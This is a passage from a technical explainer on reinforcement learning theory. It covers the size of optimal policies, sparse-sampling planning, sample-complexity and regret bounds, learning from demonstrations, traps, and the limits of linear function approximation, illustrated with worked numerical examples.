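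An optimal table still exists for each of these MDPs, and theorems about optimal policies apply to it. But as n grows, no agent of practical size and speed can follow the table or come close to its performance from every starting state.

Liberatore's proof, whose conference version also dates from 2002, uses an MDP with a single starting state. The agent spends many steps generating a random logical formula with n variables. It then declares the formula satisfiable (true for at least one setting of its variables) or unsatisfiable, and finally generates a random setting. Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random setting makes the formula true and 1 otherwise. If at least one of the 2ⁿ settings works, "satisfiable" earns at least 3 − 1/2ⁿ on average, and if none works it earns 1. An optimal policy must therefore classify every formula correctly.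 A small circuit for such a policy would decide satisfiability, which would put NP inside P/poly. Most theorists consider this very unlikely.

This result covers only exactly optimal policies, and in this MDP a one-line policy is nearly optimal. The agent's formula has 8n³ conditions, and a given setting of the variables meets each one with probability 7/8, so almost every formula is unsatisfiable. With ten variables there are 8,000 conditions, and an agent that always declares "unsatisfiable" loses less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of expected reward, even though the size of the exactly optimal policy grows faster than any polynomial in n. The theorem of Allender and colleagues does not have this limitation because it covers approximate policies, and it also needs a weaker assumption.

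Both proofs need an assumption of this sort. Liberatore shows that if every problem in PSPACE had a polynomial-time algorithm, every factored MDP with a polynomial deadline would have a small optimal policy, as long as the policy may use the history. An unconditional proof that some of these policies must be large would therefore settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

### Simple rules with complicated values

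*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compares the size of an environment's rules with the size of its optimal Q-function. The comparison needs no unproved assumption because it uses a weaker kind of circuit. The depth of these circuits (the number of gates on the longest path from input to output) must stay constant as the number of inputs grows, though each gate may take any number of inputs. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that small circuits of this kind can't compute parity (whether an odd number of the input bits are ones) or majority (whether more than half are).

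The warm-up example has n bits, and each action flips two of them. The agent earns a reward when all the bits are zero. Flipping two different bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only from states with an even number of ones. The rules are simple, but a circuit must compute parity to tell whether a state has any value.

The main construction, the majority MDP, has n data bits and a pointer. One action flips the data bit at the pointer. The other moves the pointer to the next position in a fixed order until it reaches the last one, where it stays. The agent earns 1 for each step on which the data bits match a target pattern and the pointer is at the last position. With seven data bits, the process lasts 15 steps and the pointer needs seven moves. If three bits are wrong, the agent also needs three flips, leaving 15 − 7 − 3 = 5 rewarded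 steps. In general, the value of a starting state with k wrong bits is n + 1 − k.

A small constant-depth circuit can compute the transitions and the reward but not the optimal values, because these determine k, and the leading binary digit of k shows whether most of the bits are wrong. Such a circuit can't compute the optimal Q-values either, since they determine the optimal values. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to versions in which a flip works only if a randomly drawn condition on the data bits holds, and they compare such conditions to the rules that limit moves in chess.

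The optimal policy, by contrast, flips the bit at the pointer if it is wrong and otherwise moves on. A small constant-depth circuit can compute this policy, so the result shows a gap in complexity between the environment and its Q-function, but not between the environment and its optimal policy.

Deeper circuits can also compute the values with a modest number of gates. They can count the wrong bits by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, with a depth that grows only slowly with n. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether there are broad classes of MDPs with a similar gap for deeper circuits. The result applies even less to neural networks, whose units compute weighted sums. For a fixed target, n + 1 − k is a weighted sum of the data bits plus a constant, so a single unit can compute the exact value in all the starting states that the proof uses.

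Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments on five simulated robots. They trained an agent on each, recorded its behavior, and fitted small neural networks to the transitions, the rewards and the agent's estimated Q-function. In all five environments, the error relative to the size of the fitted quantity was largest for the Q-function. This held for several network sizes and for other ways of estimating the Q-function. But a simulated robot moves only a little per step, so a network can predict the next state fairly well by copying the present one, which may account for part of the gap. The experiments also did not test how hard the policy is to fit.

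Dong, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an environment with simple rules and a complicated optimal policy. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and for each action, the graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces. The graph of the optimal policy has exponentially many pieces, and the optimal Q-function is a fractal, with no smooth stretch anywhere. They prove that neural networks of polynomial size fall short of the optimal return. Applying a simple rule repeatedly can produce this kind of complexity. For example, doubling a number and dropping the whole part gives a graph with two straight pieces, but doing this ten times gives a graph with 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Zhu and colleagues object that the environment is very special and that counting pieces doesn't work as a measure of complexity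 for functions in general.

### Storing a model and searching

If the rules are short and the policy is long, an agent can store the rules and work out each action when it needs one. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, give a method that works for any MDP with a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a random next state. To choose an action, the agent does the following:

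1. From the current state, call the simulator C times for each action.
2. Do the same from every state that comes back, and continue until the tree is H levels deep.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Work back up the tree. The estimate for an action is its reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states, and the value of a state is the highest estimate among its actions.
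5. Take the action with the highest estimate at the top, observe the real next state, and start again from there.

Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to sampled states worth 4, 5 and 6, while another earns 1 and leads to states worth 2, 2 and 5. With γ = 0.9, the estimates are 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the agent takes the first action.

With k actions, each decision takes about (kC)^H simulator calls. Kearns and colleagues prove that for any margin ε, some choice of C and H keeps the policy's expected return within ε of optimal from every state. The required C and H depend on ε, the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the number of actions, but not on the number of states, which may be infinite. The number of states doesn't matter because the agent needs only the average value of the possible next states, which it can estimate from a few samples even if they give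 a poor picture of all the possibilities. Similarly, an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

The number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the depth H. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 1 (a tenth of the highest possible return), the formulas in the proof give a depth of 79 and about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples per action. A single decision then takes more than 10⁸⁷⁰ calls, which far exceeds the number of legal Go positions. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels reduces the number of calls to roughly its square root, which is still too many to run.

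An agent that knows only what the simulator returns cannot always avoid making exponentially many simulator calls. Kearns and colleagues prove this by placing a reward at a random leaf of a binary tree of depth H. Finding it takes on the order of 2^H calls. Agents can do much better in favorable cases. When many paths lead to the same states, the agent can merge them, and if it can reach only N₀ states, the tree never grows wider than N₀. The agent can also replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with value estimates from earlier learning, so that a shallower search is enough.

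Kearns and colleagues regard the search procedure as a policy, since it gives an action for every state. If the simulator has a short description, so does the procedure, whereas a table for n yes-or-no variables needs an entry for each of the 2^n states.

| Form of the policy | What the agent stores | Work for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 2ⁿ rows | one lookup |
| Decision diagram | from one node to exponentially many | at most n questions |
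| Simulator with sparse sampling | a short program | about (kC)^H simulator calls |

A policy can also mix these forms, as the perfect checkers program does by storing part of its proof and recomputing the rest. The theorem of Allender and colleagues allows all of these forms, because it rules out only policies that are both small and fast. In their MDP, reward comes only when Arthur has finished, so a search would have to look ahead through the whole game.

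### Environments with more structure

The worst-case theorems show that an environment with a short list of rules may have no small policy that performs well. This is true even when each variable has a constant number of influences and the reward depends on one bit, as in the MDPs of Allender and colleagues. Any guarantee must come from some further property of the environment. In the machine with twenty lights, for example, the agent needs to know only whether any light is on.

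The theorems do not show that large policies are typical. Their MDPs are designed to carry out hard computations, and factories or robots may have nothing comparable. Lusena and colleagues make the same point about algorithms, noting that a fast method finds a nearly optimal policy in many cases but that nobody can guarantee this for all cases. The theorems also describe how policy size grows as n increases without limit, so they give no minimum size for the policy of any one environment, such as the factory with 28 variables.

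Researchers have no general test for whether an environment has a small, good policy. They can show that one exists by finding it, as Hoey and colleagues did. An exact method like theirs also shows that the policy is optimal or very close to it. If a trained neural network gets a high return, that proves a good policy of that size exists, but it doesn't show how much higher a larger policy's return could be.

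## How much experience it takes to learn a table

Even when an optimal policy is both short and fast, an agent that doesn't know the environment's rules has to find it from experience. If the rows of the table are independent, the agent needs separate experience for each one. Q-learning changes only one entry at a time. In the corridor, a better algorithm could calculate the value of going right in room 1 from the value of room 2, but it would first have to observe where "right" leads in room 1. If an action can have unrelated effects in different states, observations from rooms 2 and 3 don't show where it leads in room 1.

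The usual measure of the experience required is sample complexity, the number of observations an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the optimum.

### A better action hidden in every state

Suppose every state has four levers. Three of them give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the fourth gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. After n pulls of a lever, the observed frequency of reward typically differs from the true probability by about 0.5/√n. With 25 pulls this error is 0.1, as large as the difference between the best lever and the others, so identifying the best lever reliably takes several times as many pulls. If the difference were half as large, the agent would need four times as many pulls.

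The best lever can be in a different position in each state, so the agent has to test the levers again in every state. With 100 states and four levers in each, trying every lever 25 times takes 10,000 pulls. If the agent skips a state and guesses at random there, it has a three in four chance of choosing the wrong lever.

When rewards continue over many steps, a tiny difference in probability can have a large effect on the return. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) uses this to prove a stronger lower bound. In its construction, each action leads to its own room, where the agent earns 1 per step. After each step, the agent stays with probability p and otherwise moves to a dead end with no rewards, so the room is worth 1/(1 − γp), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a room is worth 75 if the agent leaves it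 with probability 0.337% per step, and 76 if that probability is 0.319%. To find this difference of 1 in value, the agent has to detect a difference of 0.018 percentage points in the frequency of a rare event. The typical sampling error falls to that size only after about 107,000 observations of the room.

The same calculation works for other discount factors. The probability of leaving is of order 1 − γ, and so is the variance of each observation. A change of ε in the value corresponds to a change of order (1 − γ)²ε in the probability. Dividing the variance by the square of this change gives 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) observations per room. With S states and A actions, the total is of order

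S × A / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) report gaps in the proof of the 2013 version of this lower bound. They give a new proof for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each state-action pair. For learners that choose each sample based on earlier ones, they cite a 2020 bound by Feng and colleagues, which is the same apart from a logarithm.

### Matching the bound with a simulator

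An agent with a simulator that it can start in any state can match this rate with a simple method:

1. Call the simulator n times for every state-action pair.
2. Estimate each transition probability by the fraction of calls that led to that next state.
3. Compute the optimal policy as if these estimates were exact.

Earlier analyses of this method gave a bound with (1 − γ)⁴ in place of (1 − γ)³, because they assumed a worst-case error at every step. Azar and colleagues showed that the variance of the return satisfies an equation like the Bellman equation, but with the variance added at each step in place of the reward. The total variance can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², so the steps can't all be as uncertain as the earlier analyses assumed.

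Their result covers estimating Q-values with an error below 1. Zurek and Chen proved the same rate for finding a policy, with any margin up to 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return. The full expression also contains the logarithm of SA/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The examples below have four actions and leave out this logarithm and the constants.

| States | Discount factor | Error ε | Samples |
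|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 1 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 10 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (100 yes-or-no variables) | 0.99 | 1 | 5 × 10³⁶ |

The first row allows an error of 1% of the highest possible return and requires a million samples per pair. At a million calls a second, sampling all the pairs takes about 11 hours. The fourth row also allows an error of 1%, because its highest possible return is 1,000, and it requires ten times as many samples per pair.

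The constants in these bounds matter. For the first row and a 95% chance of success, Zurek and Chen's upper bound is about 9 × 10¹⁴ samples, or 28 years of calls. Their lower bound is 6.6 million, or about 165 per pair. The theorems establish how the number of samples needed grows, but for this environment the bounds differ by eight orders of magnitude.

For the environment with 100 variables, the constants make no practical difference. At a billion calls a second, even one call for each pair would take more than 10,000 times the age of the universe. The bound applies to a learner that must handle any environment with that many states, including those without a short description. A learner that knows in advance that the environment has some structure may need far fewer samples. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), structure can reduce the factors S and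 A, but the dependence on 1/ε² and on a power of the number of steps remains.

### Regret and optimism

Without a simulator, an agent has to walk to the states it wants to learn about, and it may lose reward on the way. Theorists usually study this in episodes of H steps, after which the agent starts again. They measure the loss by the regret:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V∗(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ)]

Here K is the number of episodes, sₖ is the starting state of episode k, and πₖ is the policy the agent follows in that episode. If the best possible expected return is 10 and the agent's policies in three episodes have expected returns of 4, 7 and 9, the regret is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. An agent that never improves has a regret proportional to K. If the regret grows only as √K, the average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so it halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

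The agent must try actions that look worse in case they are better, but not for too long. Most algorithms with good guarantees do this through optimism under uncertainty, which means treating each action as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. Suppose one lever has given an average reward of 0.6 over 100 pulls, and another has given a reward of 1 once in four pulls and nothing otherwise. If a lever's score is its average reward plus a bonus of 1/√n after n pulls, the first scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and the second 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the agent pulls the second. If that pull gives no reward, the second lever's score falls to 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65, and the agent returns to the first. Choosing the action with the highest score therefore leads either to a good reward or to data that lower the score.

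Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to MDPs in an algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, its simpler version works as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all the data so far.
2. Compute Q-values backwards from the last step of the episode. Add to each entry a bonus proportional to H/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that pair. Give untried pairs the highest possible value, H.
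3. Follow the policy that these Q-values imply for one episode, add the new data, and repeat.

With high probability, the computed values are never below the true optimal ones, so the loss in an episode is at most the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of its own policy. This overestimate comes mostly from the bonuses along the agent's path. The bonuses for a pair that the agent tries n times add up to about 2H√n. The total over all pairs is highest when the KH steps are spread evenly over the SA pairs, which gives about 2H√(SAHK). A refined version sets the bonus from the observed variance of the next state's value, which lowers the regret to the order of H√(SAK). However, the guarantee reaches this rate only after about H³S³A steps, which is 4 × 10¹⁸ steps for a problem with 10,000 states, four actions and 100 steps per episode.

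Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed this waiting period. They study environments whose transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next, so the table needs a row for each state at each step. For any number of episodes, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

min{√(SAH³K), HK}

apart from logarithms. This matches the known lower bound. The HK term is trivial, since no agent can lose more than H in an episode. With the same 10,000 states, the first term becomes the smaller one after about four million episodes. The algorithm finds a policy within ε of optimal after about SAH³/ε² episodes, which is 4 × 10¹⁰ for an error of 1. No algorithm could improve on this order even with a simulator, so having to walk to each state does not make the problem harder in this sense. But the bound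 on the regret also contains the square root of a logarithm to the fifth power. In this example, that power alone is more than 10⁸.

The lower bound also relies on a hidden action. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) constructs a problem in which the agent chooses how long to wait before moving down a tree of states. At the bottom, each action leads to a good or a bad final state with equal probability, except that one action at one leaf and one time has a slightly higher chance of reaching the good state. There are on the order of HSA combinations of time, leaf and action to check. The good state gives reward for up to H steps, so raising the probability of reaching it by ε/H is enough to raise the return by ε. Detecting that difference takes about H²/ε² tries per combination, or on the order of SAH³/ε² tries in total.

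Learning for several reward functions at once takes little more experience than learning for one. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound that multiplies SAH³/ε² by the smaller of log M and S, where M is the number of reward functions. For a thousand reward functions, log M is about 7. The factor can stop growing at S because an agent with a good enough estimate of all the transitions can compute a policy for any reward.

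### A combination lock

Poor exploration can make even a small table slow to learn. For example, a combination lock with 20 positions and two buttons has a table of 20 rows and 40 Q-values. At each position, one button moves the lock to the next position and the other ends the episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 only when it passes the last position.

An agent that presses buttons at random opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs about a million episodes on average. Q-learning that starts from a table of zeros and breaks ties at random does no better, because all its entries stay at zero until the first success and it chooses buttons at random until then. In their paper on UCBVI, Azar and colleagues note that random exploration in general may take exponentially long because it is undirected.

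An optimistic agent that knows the lock has no random element opens it by the 21st episode. It assumes that every untried button may lead to the reward, and each failed episode eliminates one of the 20 wrong buttons. UCBVI would need more episodes because it allows for chance, but the number would not double with each extra position.

The problem becomes much harder if the agent can't see the position and a wrong button doesn't end the episode. The lock then opens only after 20 correct presses in a row, and a failure doesn't reveal which press was wrong. A table with a row for each sequence of presses has about a million rows. Even an agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 episodes on average. Better exploration can only halve the time that random pressing would take, because the difficulty now comes from the size of the table.

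### Easier environments

The lower bounds above are worst-case results, meaning that for any learner, some environment of a given size requires that many samples. These environments are hard mostly because outcomes are random and actions differ by just enough to matter. If the agent knows that each action in a given state always has the same result, it needs to sample each state-action pair only once. For 10,000 states and four actions, that is 40,000 samples instead of 4 × 10¹⁰. Larger differences between actions also help. If the better lever in every state has ten times the advantage, finding it takes about a hundredth of the pulls.

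Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm has lower regret under some of these conditions, without needing them specified in advance. If the best policy earns only v∗ per episode, the regret falls to the order of √(SAH²Kv∗). For a policy that earns a total reward of 1 over 100 steps, this is a tenth of the general bound. In a nearly deterministic environment, the part of the regret that grows with K almost vanishes, leaving a fixed amount of order SAH², which they show is unavoidable. In the example this is 4 × 10⁸, equivalent to losing all the reward from four million episodes.

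The amount of experience needed also depends on which starting states the guarantee covers. Regret depends only on the return from the states where episodes begin, so an agent can ignore the rows for states it has almost no chance of reaching. A guarantee for every state, like Zurek and Chen's, has to cover those rows as well.

### Learning from demonstrations

The agent can avoid much of this work by learning from an expert. It watches the expert act for N episodes, without seeing the rewards, and then tries to do as well. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the agent copies the expert's action in every situation where it has seen one. If the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, one observation is enough to fill in that situation's row of the table.

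Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected loss is at most of order SH²/N, for S states, H steps per episode and N demonstrations. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at a certain step with probability p. The chance that all N demonstrations miss that state at that step and the next episode reaches it is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is always less than 1/N. Summing over all states and steps, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state is at most SH/N. In the worst case, the agent then receives no reward for the rest of the episode, a loss of at most H.

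For 10,000 states and episodes of 100 steps, a loss of 1 requires about 10⁸ demonstrations, compared with 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes when learning from rewards. The number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of actions, because the agent doesn't have to test the alternatives, and it grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on SH²/N in general, even if the agent can practise for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it visits. Knowing the transition probabilities helps, because the agent can then find its way back after a mistake. Their algorithm for this case has a loss of order SH^1.5/N, which reduces the number of demonstrations in the example to about 10⁷.

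Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtain a bound for any finite set of policies that contains the expert's. For a deterministic expert, the loss after n demonstrations is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set and R is the highest possible total reward. The logarithm appears because each demonstration rules out some of the candidates. Take a deterministic policy that would differ from the expert at some point in a fraction x of episodes. It agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−xn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy this bad survives is at most |Π| × e^(−xn). This becomes small once n is a little more than ln|Π|/x.

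For tables, the base-2 logarithm of the number of deterministic policies is the size of one table in bits, S × log₂ A. With 10,000 states and four actions, this is 20,000 bits, and the formula gives about 11 million demonstrations for R = 100, a loss of 1 and a 95% chance of success. If the expert's actions may also depend on the step number, the table and the number of demonstrations are both 100 times as large. Foster and colleagues use this to explain the factor of H² in the earlier result, which allows a separate table for each step. When one policy serves for all steps, the factor is only H. They also trained neural networks to imitate experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As their theory predicts, longer episodes did not increase the loss as a share of the possible reward.

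In the environment with 100 yes-or-no variables, a table takes 2.5 × 10³⁰ bits. But suppose the agent knows that some 1,000-bit description specifies the expert's policy. At most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies can be described this way, so for the same R, loss and confidence, the formula gives about 560,000 demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. The agent might still need an impractical amount of computing time to find a policy that fits the demonstrations.

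Learning from rewards can take far more experience than learning from demonstrations, even when the set of policies is small. The lock that hides its position has 2²⁰ possible combinations, so the logarithm is only 20 bits, and one demonstration reveals the right combination. Without a demonstration, the agent has to try about half of them. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) shows that when the agent has a simulator, the number of samples it needs depends on the spanning capacity of the set of policies, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies can reach at a single step of some deterministic environment. The agent needs at least on the order of C/ε² samples, where C is the spanning capacity, and at most about H × log|Π| times that. For the lock's combinations, C is 2²⁰.

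### Traps

All the guarantees so far for learning from rewards assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, either by starting a new episode or by calling a simulator. An agent that gets only one attempt may be unable to recover. Suppose it faces two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a room that gives no reward and has no exit. In a second environment, the rooms are swapped. The agent can't tell the two environments apart before it chooses, so it takes the left door with the same probability q in both. It gets trapped with probability q in one environment and 1 − q in the other, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. After a million steps, its expected loss in that environment is at least 500,000.

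More time doesn't help, because an agent behind the wrong door can learn of its mistake but can't undo it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a pair of environments with swapped actions to show that no algorithm can avoid traps in every environment. Regret that grows more slowly than time is therefore impossible without further assumptions, even with finitely many possible environments. Prior knowledge that the left door is probably safe would improve the average result, but an agent relying on it would still fail where the left door is the trap.

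A common assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. Zurek and Chen measure this by the diameter D, the largest expected number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route. The corridor of three rooms has a diameter of 2, and the environments with two doors have an infinite diameter. For agents that maximise their average reward per step, Zurek and Chen prove that about SAD/ε² simulator samples are enough, and necessary in the worst case, apart from constants and a logarithm.

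If there may be traps, the agent can ask a mentor who knows where they are. If the mentor always gives the same answer in a given state, the agent needs to ask at most once per state of a finite table, but this is impractical with 2¹⁰⁰ states. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, found an algorithm that works even with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, so the agent asks less and less often. This requires the agent to be able to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains why some such assumption is to be expected. If any departure from the mentor's choice could be a catastrophe, and answers for one state were no guide to its neighbours, the agent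 could not risk a single wrong guess. An agent that uses a table with independent entries is in this position.

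## Learning with shared parameters instead of separate entries

Function approximation lets an agent apply what it learns in one state to others. The agent computes every action or value from one set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, so adjusting them for one state also changes the output for others. Neural networks work this way, often with millions of parameters. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) gives the example of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, where an agent that learns to avoid cars in one lane can avoid them in the other lanes too.

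### Two parameters for the corridor

In the corridor of three rooms, let x be −1, 0 and 1 for rooms 1, 2 and 3, and let the agent go right with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(wx + b)))

The parameter b shifts the preference for "right" equally in every room, and w makes it stronger in rooms nearer one end. When both are zero, the agent goes right half the time in every room. Suppose it goes right in room 3 and earns a reward of 1. A common learning rule moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the logarithm of that action's probability. With a step size of 1, w and b both rise to 0.5.

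| Probability of going right | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After it, with two shared parameters | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| After it, with a softmax table | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

The agent with shared parameters now prefers "right" in room 2, which happens to be correct, although it has never gone right there. But suppose the controls in room 2 are reversed, so that "left" leads to room 3. With its parameters reset to zero, the agent goes left in room 2 and earns 1, and the same rule lowers b by 0.5. The probability of going right falls to 0.38 in all three rooms, even though "right" is still the better action in rooms 1 and 3.

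More training can't fully solve this problem. As x increases, wx + b changes sign at most once, so the two parameters can produce only six of the eight deterministic policies. They can't produce right-left-right or left-right-left. With the reversed controls, right-left-right is optimal and worth 9 from room 1, while the best of the six policies they can produce is worth 4.74.

The advantage of sharing parameters grows with the size of the problem. A corridor with 1,000 rooms has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and two parameters can express 2,000 of them. Specifying one of these 2,000 takes 11 bits, while specifying a table takes 1,000. If the expert's policy is among the 2,000, Foster and colleagues' bound implies that the agent needs far fewer demonstrations to imitate it.

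### Good features are not always enough

Many theorems about function approximation use features, which are d numbers φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a) that describe each state-action pair. The agent estimates the Q-value as a weighted sum of the features and learns the weights. A table is the special case with one feature per pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Even if a few hundred features are enough to compute the optimal Q-values, the agent may still need a lot of experience to find the weights.

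Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that this is false in general. Their environment resembles the binary tree of Kearns and colleagues, in which the agent goes left or right at each of H levels and has to check on the order of 2^H states to find the one that gives a reward of 1. Nothing is random, and the search takes this long even if the agent knows the layout of the tree. Du and colleagues then add features that seem helpful:

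1. Give every state a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. When d is large, different vectors are almost perpendicular, so the product of any two is close to 0, while the product of a vector with itself is 1.
2. At each level, exactly one state lies on the path to the reward. Its optimal value is 1, and all the others have value 0.
3. Use that state's vector as the weights for the level. The weighted sum is then about 1 for the state on the path and within a small error δ of 0 for the others.

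Some set of weights therefore gives every optimal value to within δ. But the vectors are random and contain no information about where the reward is, so the agent has to search as before. The construction needs on the order of H/δ² features. With 100 levels and an error of 0.1, the formula in the theorem reaches 2¹⁰⁰ at about 111,000 features, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ states. The same bound holds even if the features can approximate the Q-values of every policy this well.

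Features that can express the optimal policy exactly don't help either. In the tree, the policy needs only one weight per level, positive for left and negative for right. A tree with 20 levels therefore needs only 20 weights, but finding their signs is as hard as opening the combination lock that hides its position. Du and colleagues extend this result to trees where every state has a single best action and the weights separate it from the alternative by a clear margin.

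In each of these cases, the agent could find suitable weights from a moderate number of examples if someone chose the right states and labelled them with the correct values or actions. A demonstration would give this help for the lock. Without such help, the agent doesn't know which states need accurate estimates.

Du and colleagues left open whether an agent can learn efficiently when the optimal Q-values are exactly a weighted sum of the features. Wen and Van Roy had shown in 2013 that it can if transitions and rewards are deterministic. An optimistic agent predicts the highest return that fits its data. Each wrong prediction gives it a new equation for the d weights, and after d independent equations it knows them all.

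This argument fails when rewards are random. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that the number of simulator calls needed can be exponential in d or in H, whichever is smaller. In their environment, each state offers a huge number of actions with nearly perpendicular feature vectors, and one of these vectors also gives the correct weights. Rewards come only at the last step, where the best action's advantage is exponentially small and hidden by the randomness of the rewards. The advantage grows with each step back towards the start, so an agent that can't detect it loses a lot of reward.

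This proof uses exponentially many actions, but *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) gives a lower bound for a small number of actions. It also points out that having many actions can't fully explain the difficulty, because fitting a weighted sum of d features to labelled examples takes a moderate number of examples however many actions there are.

Learning becomes efficient under stronger conditions. According to Du and colleagues and Weisz and colleagues, any of the following is enough:

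- The optimal Q-values are an exact weighted sum of the features, and both transitions and rewards are deterministic.
- The optimal Q-values are an exact weighted sum, the best action beats every other by a fixed gap, and the agent has a simulator.
- The Q-values of every policy are an exact weighted sum, and the agent has a simulator. Small errors are tolerable if the agent accepts a loss about √d times as large.
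- The transition probabilities and rewards are themselves weighted sums of the features.

The simulator can be decisive. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) cites a 2021 proof by Wang, Wang and Kakade that an agent without a simulator faces an exponential lower bound even with a constant gap. Any of these conditions is also hard to apply to a video game or a robot because, as Conserva and colleagues note, nobody has features for such environments that are known to satisfy them.

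### How learning can settle on the worst policy

An agent with function approximation can also fail when it has all the data it needs. With a table, policy iteration never lowers the value of any state. Approximate policy iteration fits its values to the states that the current policy visits, then switches to the action with the highest estimated value in each state. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) describes a five-state environment in which this method always ends with the worst policy.

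The agent starts in state A. Going left takes it through B and D to the end, and going right takes it through C and E. The step out of A earns no reward. The agent has one value for A, one shared by B and E, and one shared by C and D.

| State | Path | Reward on leaving | True value | Estimate under "right" | Estimate under "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | left | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | left | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
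| C | right | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| E | right | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Going right earns 2 in total and going left earns 0. Suppose the agent starts with the better policy and goes right. It visits C and E, so it sets the shared value of C and D to 2 and the shared value of B and E to 3. These values are exactly correct for C and E. The agent then compares its options in A. Left leads to B, with an estimate of 3, and right leads to C, with an estimate of 2, so it switches to left.

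The agent now visits B and D and changes the estimates to 0 and −1, which are again correct for the states it visits. Left still looks better, because the estimate is 0 for B and −1 for C, so the agent goes left forever. If it starts by going right with probability ρ, the estimates for B and C are 3ρ and 3ρ − 1, so left looks better by 1 for any ρ.

This agent can represent the optimal policy, since any values with B below C would produce it. But to choose an action in A, the agent compares its estimates for B and C, and under either deterministic policy, one of those estimates comes from a state on the other path. With separate entries for all five states, the agent would estimate B at 0 and C at 2, and it would go right. If the rewards come in a different order, with −1 and then 1 on the left path, the agent instead alternates between the two policies forever.

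Young and Sutton found the same failure in Q-learning and in two actor-critic algorithms, which adjust a policy gradually using estimated values. All three consistently converged to the worse policy. They also trained small neural networks on a version in which every state had its own input but neighbouring inputs were hard to separate. Networks with four hidden units learned the better policy, though slowly. When the networks had only two, 23 of the 30 runs converged to the values of the worse policy and the other seven kept switching.

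The failure depends on using estimated values to choose actions. Algorithms that follow the gradient of the actual return can get stuck at a local optimum, but the best policy they can represent is always a stable point. A network large enough to represent the states separately can also avoid the problem. An Atari game is 2 to 4 kilobytes, while a network that plays it may have over 4,000 kilobytes of parameters. Young and Sutton argue that this comparison is misleading because more realistic environments will be much larger than the agents in them.

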